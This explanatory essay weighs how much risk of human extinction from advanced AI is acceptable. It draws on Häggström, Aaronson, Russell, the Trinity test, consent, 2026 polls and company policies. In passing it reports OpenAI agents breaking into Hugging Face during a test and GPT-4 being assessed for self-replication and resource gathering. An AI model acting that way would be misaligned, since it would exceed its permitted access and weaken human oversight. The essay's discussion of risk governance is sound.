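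Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing in August 2025. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason to hold back than the driver has. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, both in possible benefits and in lives. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

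He is right about permission, but the other two differences could count for or against taking the risk. An unreliable estimate can be too high as well as too low, so it is a reason for restraint only if bad possibilities deserve extra weight. If the gains and losses are both larger, the answer depends on which has grown more. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. A 1% risk might then be worth taking, and Bostrom thinks people now alive are in roughly this position. The taxi case is a good argument against risking everyone's life for a small improvement in chatbots, but a weaker one when the possible gain is a cure for ageing.

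### A personal limit of 2 per cent

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development.

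Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. An AI clever enough to be terrifying might also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, or explain what came before the Big Bang. He would not want the answers if everyone died right afterwards. He was also pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help. Less than two weeks later he estimated the risk of extinction at about 2%, which was exactly his limit. One reader had already objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, in which case Aaronson would have had to stop under his own limit.

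Faust sells only his own soul, but someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction also bets the lives of everyone else, including people who have never heard of the Riemann hypothesis. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths.

Häggström adds that a limit of 2% can't safely apply to each new model separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same. After n releases, the total risk is

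1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% after ten releases, passes 50% after 35 and reaches 87% after a hundred.

This assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If all the danger came from one unknown fact, such as whether a training method that every company uses is deadly, 35 releases might carry no more risk than one. But later models are more capable, so surviving GPT-5 is little evidence that we would survive GPT-7, and the true total is probably between the risk of one release and that of 35 independent ones. To keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. A company can't work out its share of that total without knowing how many models its competitors will release, so someone has to set a limit for all of them together.

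### The bomb that might have burned the sky

Scientists took a risk of this kind before companies did. In 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were preparing a test detonation called Trinity. Some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought it would not, and three of them studied the question more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

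The test went ahead in July 1945. The report dates from 1946, so that version can't have guided the decision, but it shows that some doubt remained after the test. Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model although its report said that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that fully understanding these risks would need further research.

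The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the senior Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure is second-hand and appeared 14 years after the first atomic bomb test. If it is accurate, Compton's limit was more than 6,000 times as strict as Aaronson's.

The physicists could also use known physics to calculate how fast a reaction in the air would lose heat, and scientists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligence would do. In both cases, however, a small group decided to take the risk without asking the people who would die if the worst happened.

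### Limits for reactors, airliners and AI

Governments already set limits on the risk from dangerous technologies. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe generally expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be less likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, nuclear plants in Europe must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year (speech reported in Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). He infers that an acceptable risk of extinction must be lower still, and has put it between one in 100 million and one in a billion (interview in Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, 2025).

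The table treats Russell's limits for extinction as yearly limits. It assumes that a plane carries 200 people and that a meltdown kills about 4,000, the toll Russell gives for Chernobyl in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*.

| Event | Highest acceptable probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that destroys an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per hour of flight | 200 | 0.0000002 per hour |
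| Meltdown at one nuclear plant | 1 in 10 million a year | 4,000 | 0.0004 a year |
| Extinction from AI, Russell's stricter limit | 1 in 1 billion a year | 8.2 billion | 8.2 a year |
| Extinction from AI, Russell's looser limit | 1 in 100 million a year | 8.2 billion | 82 a year |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, Compton's reported limit | 3 in 1 million, once | 2.3 billion | 7,000 |
| Existential catastrophe, Aaronson's limit | 2%, once | 8.2 billion | 164 million |

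Russell's comparisons are rather loose. He told Whitworth that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and told the meeting in New Delhi that it is off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. Koch quotes him as using one in a million, not one in ten million, as the limit for a meltdown. Part of the problem is that he compares a yearly limit with estimates that cover many years. A 10% risk is ten million times as high as one in 100 million, but spread over ten years it is only about a million times the limit each year. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact factor. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 5,000 times his looser limit.

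His limits are lenient by the standard he appeals to. If the risk of extinction could cause no more expected deaths than the risk of a meltdown at one nuclear plant, the limit would be about one in 20 trillion a year. But that limit ignores benefits, and a superintelligence might bring much larger ones than a nuclear plant does. Cutting a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to one in 100 million would save, on average, about 8,100 people now alive. If AI could prevent a tenth of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, about as many people would die because of a half-day delay as the extra safety would save. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the same cut in risk would save about ten billion lives on average, far more than the half-day delay would lose.

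Aaronson also thinks fear of nuclear power did great harm. In his view, activists and regulators made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels, which worsened climate change. One of his readers replied that nobody knows whether a world with many more reactors would have gone well. The example still shows that a strict limit on one danger can increase another.

It is also hard to show that a company has met the limit. Engineers can test the parts of a plane separately, regulators have records from millions of flights, and after a crash other people can find the cause and fix it. None of this is possible for extinction. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell himself says that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly easy for a plane. He told Whitworth that building AI more powerful than people would be like putting the whole world on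 a plane that takes off and never lands.

So demanding proof that the risk is below one in 100 million would amount to a ban until the science improves. Russell seems content with that. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants developers to have to show that their system is safe before they can proceed, as makers of planes and medicines already do.

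This rule about who must prove safety applies to AI better than the numbers do, and it doesn't require agreement on the probability of extinction. But enforcing it only at release could be too late. Häggström notes that a company has to run a model internally to test it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Asking eight billion people

A doctor normally needs a patient's informed consent before exposing them to a serious risk. It seems natural to expect the same of AI companies. Russell asks what gives people who want to hurry AI development the right to risk human extinction "without asking us".

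Häggström thinks the medical rule of informed consent can't simply be extended to everyone, and cites a problem raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person had a veto, nobody could carry out a large project, because someone always objects. Even if only one person in a billion refused, eight people would veto superintelligence, and a few objectors could have stopped electricity or the railways. But Hansson says that if people can't refuse, it is wrong to speak of informed consent.

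A universal veto could also block a ban, because someone dying of cancer who hopes that AI will find a cure has not consented to waiting. One reply is that people need permission to endanger others, but not to refrain from building something that might save them. This is a good defence of a company that decides to stop, but a weaker defence of a government that forces everyone else to stop, because the government would be preventing people from helping a patient who wants their help.

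Aaronson objects that nobody voted on the printing press, cars or the internet either, though each transformed society. He also asks what right anyone has to take language models away now that people use them. His examples reasonably answer the complaint that AI will change people's jobs without their agreement. They are less convincing about extinction, because people who dislike the effects of cars can still restrict them.

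Häggström wants democratic rather than individual consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025, he thought neither condition was met anywhere.

The leading American companies answer to a country with about 4% of the world's population, but everyone would bear the risk of extinction. Even an ideal election would exclude children and future generations. If 60% of all people accepted a 5% risk of extinction, the other 3.3 billion would face it against their will. Democracies do impose smaller risks on people who voted against those risks. This is justified partly because the losing side can try again at the next election, which would be impossible after extinction. So a majority's approval is a better justification for a temporary pause than for launching a superintelligence.

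Attempts to prevent extinction can be undemocratic too. A winter 2025 article in New Humanist warns that frightened governments may rush laws through, skip judicial review and keep emergency powers after the panic passes. It cites a 2024 report that proposed international monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models, and acknowledged that this could "entrench authoritarian regimes". The article recommends laws that people can debate, challenge and reverse, with expiry dates that force legislators to reconsider them. These safeguards take time, which may be a serious drawback if the danger is close, but without them a different small group would be deciding for everyone without democratic consent.

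### What the public wants

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since Häggström wrote. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

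Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

The wording of a poll question matters a lot. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which used a standing survey panel. These results are compatible because a person can be concerned about a 1% risk without calling it high. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the polls.

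These answers don't show how much risk anyone would accept. A person who says AI is moving too fast might accept a 2% risk of extinction but believe the actual risk is 10%, or might accept no risk at all. They might also be thinking mainly about jobs. To find out, a pollster would have to describe a benefit, such as a cure for most diseases, and ask people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return. Even then, the answers might be unstable, because many people struggle to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

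One commenter on Häggström's blog said they would accept a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that someone should at least ask ordinary people before setting the world on fire. The polls support him insofar as they show no popular demand for faster AI development. If companies need the public's agreement to go faster, they don't have it in the United States, and polls of Americans can't count as agreement from people in other countries.

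### Who decides now

Company leaders often say they can't stop alone. In Fortune (2026), Russell says he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm. But if one company did, he says, competitors would overtake it and investors would remove its head. Gilman reports that Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense if pausing while rivals are close would only let them shape the future instead. But it weakens the promise most when competition is closest, which is when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. Anthropic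 could also make the change alone, although everyone has an interest in whether it pauses.

A company can argue that it makes everyone safer by staying in the AI race. If the risk of extinction is 10% with a careful company among the leaders and 12% if it leaves the field to careless ones, staying saves 164 million lives on average, so stopping might seem wrong. But every company can believe this about itself. Häggström describes how distrust of DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. The founders may have been sincere, but each new company added a competitor. The argument might justify staying in a race that nobody can end, but it doesn't justify opposing an agreement to slow every company down, because the careless companies would slow down too.

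The US government can overrule AI companies, at least on a danger that officials recognise. Gilman recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release, because tests had shown alarming abilities in cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to AI companies about an approval system like the one for medicines. He also said that one company head expected no serious regulation until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case.

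On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that is much weaker than the approval process for medicines. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump described it as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, The Pulse of NH reports. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, which helps after a year in which several companies missed what their systems were doing. But a company can still change a rule it finds too burdensome, as Anthropic did in February, and the people who would bear the risk have no vote on the change.
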